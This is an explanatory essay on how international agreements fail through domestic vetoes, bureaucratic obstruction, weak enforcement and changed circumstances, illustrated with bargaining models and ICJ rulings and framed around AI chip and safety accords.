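# How signed international agreements fail at home or when conditions change, and what this means for AI accords

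## How a signed agreement comes into force and can still fail

An international agreement is a commitment that governments make to one another, on anything from postal charges to nuclear weapons. Some come to nothing even after presidents and prime ministers accept them at a summit. Signing is an early step, and other people control much of what follows. Legislators may vote the agreement down, or a ministry may never write the rules needed to put it into effect. The other government may fail to hold its own firms to the terms, or the reasons for the agreement may disappear before anyone has carried it out.

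A signed agreement depends on three things. Domestic sign-off is any approval the agreement needs inside a country before officials can carry it out, from a legislature's vote to an agency's licence. Counterparty enforcement means that the other government makes its own agencies and firms do what it promised. Outside conditions are the prices, threats, technologies and alliances that made the deal attractive when the leaders signed it. A later shift in these conditions is usually called changed circumstances, a term treaty lawyers also use more narrowly for a ground for ending a treaty.

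These dependencies now matter for AI because in 2025 and 2026 governments signed deals over AI chips as well as statements on AI safety. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. An export licence is a government permit to ship a controlled product, such as an advanced AI chip, to a named buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these controls, so chips promised by a president may still need a BIS licence before they can ship.

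### Treaties, executive agreements and political statements

Who can stop an agreement depends first on its legal form. In international law, the word "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states. In American usage, it covers only agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved and the president has then ratified, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding.

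An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but it does not need a Senate vote. Commentators cited by Mulligan estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements. Some rest on a statute, as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did, and some on an earlier treaty. A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers. It is the weakest kind in domestic law, because lower courts have held that it yields to a conflicting federal statute on a subject within Congress's powers.

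A political statement creates no legal duty. Officials also call it a non-binding instrument or, in Britain, a memorandum of understanding. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 nations signed in 1975, were a political statement but still carried moral and political weight.

British and Chinese rules sort agreements in a broadly similar way, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* and China's law on concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

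| Form | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that needs ratification | Two-thirds of the Senate approves, then the president ratifies | Ministers lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days; the House of Commons can block it repeatedly | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides, then the president ratifies |
| Other binding agreement | Executive agreement, with no Senate vote | Outside the statutory scrutiny | The State Council (the cabinet) approves it, or the department that signed it files it for the record |
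| Political statement | The president alone; since September 2023 Congress must receive the text of most significant ones | Ministers have no duty to tell Parliament | Outside the 1990 law, unless the document has the nature of a treaty |

Governments often have some choice among these forms. No American court has fixed which subjects require a treaty, and the State Department weighs eight factors when choosing a form, including Congress's preference and the need to conclude an agreement quickly. British ministers have similar discretion. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, one speaker complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that a government can therefore avoid it by choosing a non-binding text.

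A political statement removes one veto but leaves the others in place. It doesn't change the law, so officials still act under existing powers and prohibitions. The next president can also drop it without anyone's approval.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

The US Supreme Court treats negotiating treaties as the president's power alone. George Washington went to the Senate in person for advice on a treaty in August 1789, but by observers' accounts he left so frustrated that he vowed never to do it again. Senators now exert their influence mostly at the end of the process. China puts more of its checks early in the process. For agreements in the name of the state or the government, a ministry drafts the Chinese text and the State Council normally has to approve it, then decide again if the talks force major changes. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reported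 further checks in regulations that took effect in January 2023. Officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, and ministries' lawyers must review the provisions before anyone signs. On paper, then, a Chinese signature has more domestic approval behind it than an American one, though outsiders will rarely learn which ministry objected to what.

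The legal effect of a signature depends on the agreement. Where a treaty provides for ratification, signing authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue, but the state has not yet consented to the obligations. From the moment it signs, however, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Other agreements bind on signature alone. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) lists "definitive signature" beside ratification among the acts that express a state's consent. Opponents of an agreement that binds on signature have no later ratification vote, so they must act before the signing or during implementation.

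Domestic approval is the stage where legislatures have their clearest veto. If all 100 US senators vote, 34 of them can stop a treaty. They can also approve it on conditions. The president cannot ratify without accepting the conditions, and a reservation, which changes what the United States owes, needs the other party's acceptance too. A yes vote can therefore reopen a bargain that the negotiators thought they had closed. Or the Senate can simply wait: the United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and US ratification came in 1988. (Some states call this step "acceptance" or "approval"; WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, gives both the same legal effect as ratification.)

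In Britain, if the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers can respond with a statement of reasons, which starts a new period of 21 sitting days. This process can in principle repeat indefinitely. The House of Lords can force ministers to give a statement but cannot stop ratification. The Gibraltar Chronicle reported in 2026 that the Commons had never passed a resolution against ratification. Ministers may avoid signing agreements that the Commons would reject, which a count of votes would not show.

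Most modern treaties come into force only after the parties exchange their instruments of ratification or deposit them with an agreed custodian, so one country's approval is not enough. Under the Chinese law, a bilateral agreement that each side must approve through its own procedure takes effect once both have finished and notified each other by diplomatic note. The slower side therefore determines the date and can delay it indefinitely. Governments sometimes apply an agreement provisionally while they wait. A US–Cuba maritime boundary agreement went to the Senate in 1978. In 2023, Mulligan described it as still unratified, with the executive branch applying it provisionally through a series of two-year executive agreements.

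A government must then fund the agreement and write it into domestic rules. US courts will not enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes an implementing law, and lower courts have said that this holds for any provision that spends money. A federal court in Connecticut wrote in 1925 that treaties were the supreme law of the land but "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". No court has settled whether Congress has a duty to provide the money, which has been disputed since the Jay Treaty with Britain. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1796 that the House of Representatives had to fund that treaty. James Madison answered that a House with no choice would be a mere instrument of another department's will.

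The order of ratification and legislation matters. If the United States ratifies a treaty and Congress then fails to pass the legislation needed to carry it out, the country is in default under international law, whatever its constitution allows. Britain usually has the legislation in place before it ratifies, so resistance in Parliament keeps it out of the treaty rather than putting it in breach.

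An American government that has done its part still depends on foreign officials to inspect, license and punish under the agreement, and it has few ways to compel them. The US Supreme Court said in 1884 that a treaty relies for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it". A national leader's support may not be enough either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president's memorandum ordering state courts to give effect to a treaty obligation did not override Texas's procedural rules, because Congress had never turned the obligation into domestic law.

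Leaving an agreement is usually easier than joining one, at least for the United States. Presidents and Congress shared the power to end treaties in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth, presidents came to do it alone. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the power belongs exclusively to the president and that Congress therefore cannot even require advance notice. Some scholars reject that reading, and the courts have avoided the question. Congress can still push for withdrawal. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the State Department to end an air services agreement with South Africa, which the administration then did. In China, withdrawal follows the same procedure as conclusion, so if the Standing Committee had to approve an agreement, it must also approve leaving it.

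Many agreements contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave, usually after a set notice period. That period can give a new government time to reverse the decision. When Congress authorised US membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020, but after that year's election the Biden administration rescinded it before it took effect. When outside conditions undermine an agreement, they often do so through withdrawal, because a government that no longer likes the terms can often leave lawfully without proving that anything fundamental has changed.

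### Legislative and bureaucratic vetoes

A bureaucratic veto occurs when ministers, officials or agencies block an agreement that their government's leader has accepted. When the Senate rejects a treaty, it does so publicly, on a known date and before ratification, so the country has not broken the treaty. Officials, however, can obstruct an agreement after it has become binding, without announcing anything, and the other government may be unable to tell resistance from ordinary slowness.

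A leader could in principle overrule the officials, which no president can do to the Senate. That makes the evidence harder to read. Overruling a ministry costs time and perhaps a resignation, and a leader may give way for that reason. But a leader who has come to regret an agreement may also be glad of a ministry to blame. Obstruction can take several forms:

- Refusal to countersign. Under the Chinese law the president signs an instrument of ratification and the foreign minister countersigns it. Where a rule of this kind exists, a minister who withholds the second signature leaves the leader with an incomplete document.
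- Delay. The British 21-day period starts only when ministers lay the treaty before Parliament, so a department that is never quite ready can hold up ratification without opposing it.
- Narrow interpretation. Outside the courtroom it is mostly the executive branch that decides what an agreement requires, and US judges give its reading "great weight" when a dispute does reach them. An agency that read a duty to approve exports as a duty to consider applications would have kept the wording and emptied the promise.
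- Unfunded duties. Officials accept the task and assign no staff or budget to it. The fault may lie with the legislature, with a finance ministry or with the agency's own priorities, and from abroad these look alike.
- Conflicting action by another agency. One department makes the promise while a second imposes a sanction or tightens a rule that defeats it. US agencies must consult the secretary of state before they sign a binding agreement and must hand over the text within 15 days of concluding it. Those duties govern how agencies make agreements; they do not restrain a second agency afterwards.

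### Degrees of failure

Calling these agreements "failed" obscures differences in what happens to them. Some never enter into force, most obviously because a legislature or ministry withholds consent. Even then, governments may follow the text for decades, as the United States and Cuba have with their boundary agreement.

Other agreements are in force, but officials do not carry them out. The cause may be a missing statute, a domestic agency that blocks the agreement, or weak enforcement by the other side, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, winning more Senate votes would not help an agreement that a licensing office blocks.

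Other agreements work for some years before one party abandons them. Those years of compliance have some value, particularly if the aim was to slow a rival or buy time, so the date of collapse is a poor measure of such an agreement's worth.

Finally, some agreements expire after doing their work, which is not a failure. The United States and the Soviet Union meant their 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons to last five years while they negotiated a permanent one. Whether such an agreement failed depends on what the parties wanted it to do and for how long, and they may have disagreed about that. Political statements never enter into force legally, so the test for them is whether officials acted differently after their leaders signed.

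## Models of bargaining under a domestic veto

Political scientists have built simple models of a leader who bargains with a foreign government but needs approval at home. These models help explain why two leaders who both want a deal can fail to get one, and why a deal that both countries have approved may not last.

### Two-level games and win-sets

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers. A move that makes sense at one table, such as raising energy prices, may be ruinous at the other.

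Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised faster growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam argued that they did so because in each country a faction inside the government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding, but couldn't win the argument alone. Divisions at home can therefore help an agreement succeed as well as make it fail.

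Putnam used the word "ratification" for every kind of domestic approval, including the cooperation of agencies and trade unions. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain this approval in a yes-or-no choice. Two countries can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two governments are negotiating a cap on a scale from 0 to 100. Government A wants a low cap but will accept anything up to 60. Government B wants a high cap but will accept 30 or more. Each also needs approval at home. A's approvers will reject any cap above 40, and B's will reject any cap below 35.

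| Who must agree | A's side accepts | B's side accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders alone | 60 or less | 30 or more | 30 to 60 |
| Leaders and approvers | 40 or less | 35 or more | 35 to 40 |
| The same, after B's approvers raise their minimum to 45 | 40 or less | 45 or more | None |

If the leaders ignore their approvers and split the difference, they agree to a cap of 45. B's approvers accept it, but A's reject it because 45 is above their limit of 40. Any cap from 35 to 40 would have passed.

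If an election or a scare leads B's approvers to insist on at least 45, no cap satisfies everyone any more, although the two leaders would still accept anything from 30 to 60. A cap already signed at 38 could also fail if B's approvers still have to approve funding for it or issue permits under it. Roesch argues in *The Six-Party Talks* that such shifts, in Washington and in Pyongyang, determined the outcome of several agreements on North Korea's nuclear programme between 1994 and 2008.

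Strict approvers can also help a negotiator. If only A needed approval at home, the possible deals would run from 30 to 40, and splitting the difference would give 35 instead of 45. A's leader would get a lower cap by truthfully saying that nothing above 40 would pass. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and American negotiators used it in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that the new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But if A's approvers refused anything above 25, there would be no deal, because B's leader won't go below 30.

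A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the deal on the table will pass at home but that a slightly more generous one will not. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to persuade Chancellor Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that freeing them by 1981 was feasible.

Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, questions whether a small win-set always helps the negotiator, since it can also exclude deals the negotiator would have liked. Earlier models mostly had approvers compare a deal with having no deal, but real approvers may reject an acceptable offer because they expect the talks to reopen. In the example, A's approvers might turn down 38 in the hope of 35. When Humphreys allowed for this, the negotiator still benefited from needing approval in most situations where having no deal is harmful. The exceptions involved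 very impatient negotiators and stakes that are hard to divide.

Leaders can also try to widen their own win-sets. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects in return for their votes on the canal treaty. The later bargain with domestic opponents over New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, worked the same way. Putnam advised judging such payments by the swing votes they win rather than by their value to the country as a whole.

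### Why leaders sign deals that fail at home

Putnam distinguished two ways of breaking a promise: voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but gains by breaking it, and involuntary defection, in which the leader cannot deliver because domestic approval fails. His examples include the American Selling Price, a customs rule that US negotiators agreed to abolish in the 1960s trade talks but Congress kept.

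The difference affects how the other government should respond. A threat of retaliation may stop a leader from cheating, but it will not necessarily produce the missing votes in a legislature. However, a leader who has decided to cheat can blame the legislature.

If both leaders knew every limit in the example, neither would sign at 45, so involuntary defection requires some ignorance. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993), the political scientist Keisuke Iida found that uncertainty within a country makes ratification difficult, but uncertainty between the two governments does not by itself. Iida developed this point in a 1996 model. As Humphreys explains, two countries in the model divide a fixed sum, and each domestic approver has a minimum share that the country must receive. A negotiator who doesn't know those minimums may bring home a deal that the approvers reject.

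Suppose A's leader knows only that her approvers' limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30 and 50. A deal at 45 has a 25% chance of passing, and a deal at 40 has a 50% chance. She can raise the chance by asking for a lower cap, but B's approvers accept nothing below 35, where the chance is still only 75%.

*Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) models a case in which leaders cannot learn what a legislature would approve by asking it beforehand. The existing policy sits at 1 on a line, the domestic leader would prefer 0, and the foreign leader would prefer −1. The legislature's preferred point is somewhere between 0 and 1, so it wants some cooperation, but no more than its own leader does. Only the legislature knows exactly where that point is. It can tell the leaders what it would like before the talks, but a legislature that would settle for a modest deal gains by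 sounding more reluctant than it is. Both leaders know this, so they ignore the message when they bargain.

If the leader is neutral about risk, the two sides sign a deal at 0. The legislature prefers that deal to the existing policy only if its favourite point is 0.5 or less, so it rejects the deal half the time. If the leader is more cautious, and her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the outcome's distance from 0, the deal moves to 0.2 and the chance of rejection falls to 40%. These percentages depend on Kibris's assumptions that every favourite point between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that the legislature speaks once and then votes once. Real legislators also bargain over amendments and have reputations for honesty to protect, so consultation probably helps more than it does in the model.

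Still, leaders do misread their own legislatures. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops cross Turkey and open a northern front in Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 soldiers were waiting off the Turkish coast. Parliament had approved preparatory work at ports and airfields in February, and Turkey's chief negotiator later wrote that this first vote had misled both sides. Kibris also quotes the sociologist Peter Evans, who reviewed a set of negotiations in 1993 and found no evidence that negotiators judged their own domestic politics substantially better than their counterparts abroad did.

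### Officials and other veto players

The win-set example treats "A's approvers" as one body, though they may include a legislature, two ministries and a licensing office. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, set out a bureaucratic politics model in which a government's action results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests, and may match nobody's original plan. Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) examined how departments carried out presidential decisions. Officials might misunderstand an order, lack the means to obey it, or resist it.

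Putnam thought that this school had not got much further than the principle that bureaucratic interests matter. That is fair, because almost any outcome can be explained afterwards by some official's interests. The approach is more useful for predicting which demands each department will make. In the law of the sea negotiations, for example, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. Putnam warned that if each department sets the national position on its own issue, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad.

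George Tsebelis gave a more general account in *Veto Players* (2002). He defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. But a new veto player has no effect if the existing ones are already more demanding. In the example, adding a ministry on A's side that accepts caps up to 50 changes nothing, since the legislature already refuses anything above 40, but adding one that refuses anything above 34 rules out every deal. The number of bodies that must approve an agreement is therefore a poor guide to its chances without some idea of what the strictest one will accept.

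The leader also has a veto, so an agreement can lie inside every win-set and still fail if the leader will not accept the changes needed to pass it. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80% of the US Senate and public would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted the reservations, but President Wilson refused.

A legislature usually votes on an agreement once, but a licensing office makes a new decision on every application, so the risk that officials will obstruct the agreement recurs each year it lasts.

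### How two tolerable shocks can break a deal

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model, can include that recurring risk. Suppose both countries have approved a cap, and each government decides every year whether to comply with it. Each earns R if both comply and a smaller payoff, P, if neither does. A government that cheats while the other complies earns T, the temptation payoff, which is larger than R. Once either government cheats, neither complies again.

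Let d be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, and let h be the chance each year that domestic politics ends the deal even though neither leader wants to cheat. Both sides also earn P in the years after a deal ends this way.

It is easiest to count everything as a gain over P. A cheater gains T − P once and nothing afterwards. A government that complies gains R − P this year and, with probability 1 − h, faces the same prospect next year. If V is the total value of complying, then:

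V = (R − P) + d(1 − h)V

Solving for V gives:

V = (R − P) / (1 − d(1 − h))

Complying is worthwhile if V is at least T − P. Rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

d(1 − h) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The left side is the weight of the future after allowing for domestic risk. The right side rises with the temptation to cheat. With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, the results are:

| Temptation and domestic risk | d(1 − h) | (T − R) / (T − P) | Value of complying | Gain from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
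|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, h = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 4 | Yes |
| T = 9, h = 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 10.0 | 8 | Yes |
| T = 9, h = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 7.1 | 8 | No |

The deal survives a 10% yearly domestic risk when the temptation is low, and it survives a high temptation when there is no domestic risk, but it fails when the two are combined. Someone who tested it against each shock separately would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

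At T = 9, the deal tolerates a domestic risk of only about 6% a year. If two countries each have an independent 5% chance of a domestic breakdown in a given year, the chance of at least one breakdown is almost 10%. The deal can also collapse without any legislature or ministry blocking it, because a government that expects a breakdown has less to lose by cheating now and may defect voluntarily.

### Why durable deals take longer to negotiate

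The condition suggests that governments should want long-lasting agreements. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that such agreements are also harder to reach. Two states must choose a deal before they can enforce it, and the longer it will last, the more each gains by holding out for better terms.

In his model two states choose between deal x, which the first prefers, and deal y, which the second prefers. Each waits for the other to give way, and both bear the costs of having no agreement in the meantime, c₁ and c₂ a year. The discount rate r measures how quickly they lose interest in later benefits, so a low r means that they care a great deal about the future. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is:

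(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Suppose deal x gives the first state 0.6 a year and the second 0.4, deal y reverses the shares, and each state loses 0.1 for each year of delay. The expected wait is two years at a discount rate of 10% and four years at 5%. The wait is longer at the lower rate because each state puts more value on the future benefits of its better deal, and conceding next year is little worse than conceding today.

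Domestic vetoes probably make this worse. Fearon notes that leaders may find it very hard to make new offers when each one requires a fresh consensus among agencies and interest groups. They then stick to their old positions, much as the two states in his model do.

He also points out that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect anyone to enforce. They may never conclude it, or they may agree to generous terms they don't intend to keep. A quick signature on ambitious terms is therefore weak evidence of commitment. The hardest enforcement problems may also prevent serious talks altogether, so the agreements that governments do negotiate seriously probably make enforcement look easier than it is.

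### How escape clauses can prolong cooperation

An agreement can also allow for domestic pressure in advance through an escape clause, which lets a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Each year, pressure from domestic firms makes raising barriers more or less attractive to the governments, which can't predict how strong it will be.

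If an agreement has no escape clause, a bad enough year ends cooperation for good. An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers for a year, pay a penalty openly and then return to the agreement. The government does this only when the gain from raising barriers exceeds the penalty, and otherwise complies. The other government accepts this because it may need the clause itself one day. No outside body has to collect the penalty, though someone must check that the country paid it.

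If the penalty for using the escape clause is too low, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure leaves the agreement altogether. Rosendorff and Milner found that negotiators would choose a moderate penalty, and that an agreement with the right escape clause leaves both sides at least as well off as an agreement without one.

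The earlier example gives a rough idea of the benefit. With T = 9 and h = 0.1, the deal failed because complying was worth 7.1 and cheating 8. Suppose instead that each domestic shock suspends the deal for one year, during which both governments earn P, and the deal then resumes. Complying is now worth 9.2 and the deal holds, because a shock, though as likely as before, no longer ends cooperation permanently.

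Escape clauses may also ease Fearon's problem. If a government can suspend a painful term later, it has less reason to bargain hard over it at the start. Rosendorff and Milner argue that some trade agreements would have been politically impossible without such clauses.

Rosendorff and Milner's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Most trade agreements contain some form of escape, and governments seem to use the less demanding forms heavily. Worldwide, they have invoked antidumping rules, a less demanding substitute, more than 2,000 times since 1970. The main American escape clause produced only 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won protection through it. But the two counts cover different countries and years, and Rosendorff and Milner left the more direct tests of their theory to others.

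Trade may also be an unusually favourable case for this kind of escape clause, because a country can reverse a year of higher tariffs but cannot undo what it learned from a year of weapons tests. The US–Soviet SALT agreements on strategic arms had no such clause.

### What the models cannot show

None of these models gives the probability that a particular agreement will fail. The 10% domestic risk in the example is invented, and a realistic figure would have to come from measured rates of delay and exit. Even then, an average over hundreds of old agreements might be of little use in predicting whether a new one with unusual stakes will fail.

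The limits and payoffs are even harder to determine. Fearon complained that analysts using simple games between states spend most of their effort arguing about what each side really wants. Win-sets have the same problem. Saying that a rejected deal lay outside the legislature's win-set only repeats that the legislature rejected it. The idea helps explain the rejection when there is evidence of the limit from before the vote, such as a public demand, a draft reservation or a ministry's written objection.

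The models also cannot determine whether a leader was unable or unwilling to deliver. In the repeated game, a rise in either h or T can end an agreement, and a foreign government that sees only the collapse may not know which came first. The two can also rise together, because a sudden military threat or a technical breakthrough can both make cheating more attractive and turn domestic approvers against the deal.

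## Court rulings on missing consent and changed circumstances

When an agreement collapses, the other government may not be able to tell whether its partner was unable or unwilling to carry it out. Judges who apply international law mostly don't need to know, because a state that has consented to a treaty must carry it out, and losing a vote at home is not normally an excuse.

### The rules on consent and exit

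The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). The Convention covers written agreements between states but not earlier ones, a limit that avoids reopening old boundary disputes, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The US Senate received the Convention in 1971 but has never approved it. American officials still accept much of it as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have joined a treaty.

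| Article | Situation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | A state has signed but not ratified | It must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join |
| 27 | Domestic law stands in the way of carrying out the treaty | The state cannot use that law to justify a failure to perform |
| 46 | A state broke its own rules on who may conclude treaties | Its consent still counts, unless the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance |
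| 54 | A party wants to leave | It may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree |
| 56 | The treaty has no exit clause | No party may withdraw, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it |
| 60 | The other party has committed a material breach | The injured party may end or suspend a two-party treaty |
| 62 | Circumstances have changed fundamentally | A party may end, leave or suspend the treaty, but only on strict conditions |

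Under Article 18, a government that has signed a treaty can easily end its obligations before ratifying it. President Clinton's government signed the statute of the International Criminal Court, but in 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the United Nations that the United States would not join the court and no longer had any obligations from the signature.

After ratification, article 27 rules out most domestic excuses. A state is responsible for what its ministries and agencies do, so if one of them blocks compliance with a treaty in force, the country is in breach even if the president wanted to comply. A breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Article 60 then lets the injured government stop performing its own obligations, but it does not make the other side's officials comply.

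Article 62 contains the legal doctrine of changed circumstances, also called *rebus sic stantibus*. A state that relies on it must show all of the following:

- The circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty have changed fundamentally.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
- Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

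Even then, a state cannot use the doctrine to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

### Leaders who signed without approval at home

In June 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed a declaration at Maroua, Cameroon, extending their maritime boundary. Within two months, Nigerian officers overthrew General Gowon, who had signed for Nigeria. Nigeria later denied that the declaration bound it, and the dispute reached the International Court of Justice (2002), the United Nations court that hears cases between states.

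Nigeria argued that its constitution at the time required the Supreme Military Council to approve the declaration, and that the council had never ratified it. It also argued that Cameroon should have known this. Gowon had written to Cameroon's leader in August 1974 that the views of a joint boundary commission "must be subject to the agreement of the two Governments".

The judges disagreed. States may choose whether a treaty needs ratification or binds on signature, and this one entered into force when the two leaders signed it. The judges accepted that rules on who may sign for a state are of fundamental importance. But under article 46 the violation must also be manifest, meaning "objectively evident" to a state acting normally and in good faith. A limit on a head of state's powers does not meet that test unless the state has at least properly publicised it, because other governments may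 presume that a head of state can bind the country. Governments also have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in neighbouring states.

Gowon's letter didn't help Nigeria's case, since it concerned a different meeting and the two leaders had often settled boundary problems in person. In July 1975, Nigeria had also agreed to correct an error in the declaration, and it did not claim to have challenged the text before 1977. The International Court of Justice voted 13 to three on this part of the boundary, according to its *Summaries of Judgments*. One judge, in an opinion published by Legal Tools, did not consider the declaration a treaty.

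This rule sensibly puts the risk on the country whose leader exceeded his powers, because that country is better placed to restrain him. It is harder to apply to the United States, where the two-thirds Senate vote is very well known but it is unsettled which agreements need it. A foreign government that accepted a president's signature on an executive agreement could reasonably say that any violation was not manifest.

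The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) concerned a foreign minister's signature on a much less formal document. The two countries disputed islands, shoals and a maritime boundary. In 1987 their rulers accepted a Saudi proposal to send the whole dispute to the Court, but a committee failed to agree on how to define it. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks. The minutes gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a settlement, after which the parties could go to the Court. Qatar went to the Court alone that July.

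Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of a conversation. Its foreign minister said that he had never thought he was committing his country, and that he could not have, because Bahrain's constitution required a law before any treaty on the state's territory could take effect. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had not followed its own constitutional procedure and had waited six months before trying to register the minutes with the United Nations.

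The judges held, by 15 votes to one, that the minutes were an international agreement. They looked at the text, which reaffirmed earlier commitments and set out new ones, some to be carried out at once. They thought it unnecessary to ask what the minister had intended. They also held that late registration did not affect the agreement's validity, and that any failure by Qatar to follow its own constitution did not show that it thought there was no agreement.

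The two rulings leave little room for involuntary defection as a legal defence, but they do not show that a binding signature produces compliance. The judges in the Nigerian case also awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula under a 1913 treaty and ordered Nigeria to withdraw "expeditiously and without condition". Nigeria pulled its troops out in 2006, after further negotiations, and completed the transfer in 2008.

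### Iceland's fish and Hungary's dam

Britain and Iceland settled a fishing dispute in 1961 through an exchange of notes. Britain accepted a 12-mile zone around Iceland, with a three-year transition for British boats. Iceland said it would keep working to extend the zone, but promised six months' notice of any extension and agreed that, if there was a dispute over one, either party could take it to the International Court of Justice. British negotiators had insisted on the words "at the request of either party" and on the agreement taking a binding form.

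Ten years later Iceland announced a wider, 50-mile zone, and Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear in the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973). Its foreign minister wrote that the 1961 agreement had ended, and referred to changed circumstances caused by the "ever-increasing exploitation" of the surrounding seas. He also noted that the Royal Navy had been using force against the 12-mile limit when Iceland signed.

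The judges found that the two governments had negotiated freely and as equals. On changed circumstances, they considered only the obligation Britain wanted to enforce, Iceland's promise to let the Court settle such a dispute. According to the *Summaries of Judgments*, heavier fishing might have made Iceland want a wider zone more urgently, but it had not altered that promise. The judges added that it was up to the Court to decide whether its jurisdiction had lapsed.

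In 1974 the Court ruled that Iceland could not impose the 50-mile limit on Britain. Iceland kept enforcing it and claimed a 200-mile zone the next year, which Britain accepted in 1976.

Hungary did appear in court and defend itself. A 1977 treaty committed Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a reservoir, a dam, a bypass canal and hydroelectric power plants on the Danube, and construction began in 1978, according to Quimbee's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*. Hungary stopped work in 1989, amid the fall of communism and protests about the environment. Czechoslovakia built a substitute project on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty was over, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river in October. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up.

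In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary named four changes since the 1977 treaty: the political transformation of both countries, the project's declining economic value, better knowledge of the environmental damage, and new environmental law. The judges accepted that much had changed, but they did not regard the old political system as an essential basis of consent to a treaty about electricity, shipping and flood control. They also found that lower profits had not radically transformed what each side had to do. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, because the treaty had clauses that let the parties adjust the project.

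The Court also rejected Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia's breach justified ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was unlawful, but it came after Hungary had declared the treaty terminated, and Hungary's earlier breach had contributed to it. The judges therefore found that both states had broken the treaty and that it remained in force. They told the two governments to negotiate. Slovakia returned to the Court in 1998, complaining that Hungary had not carried out the judgment.

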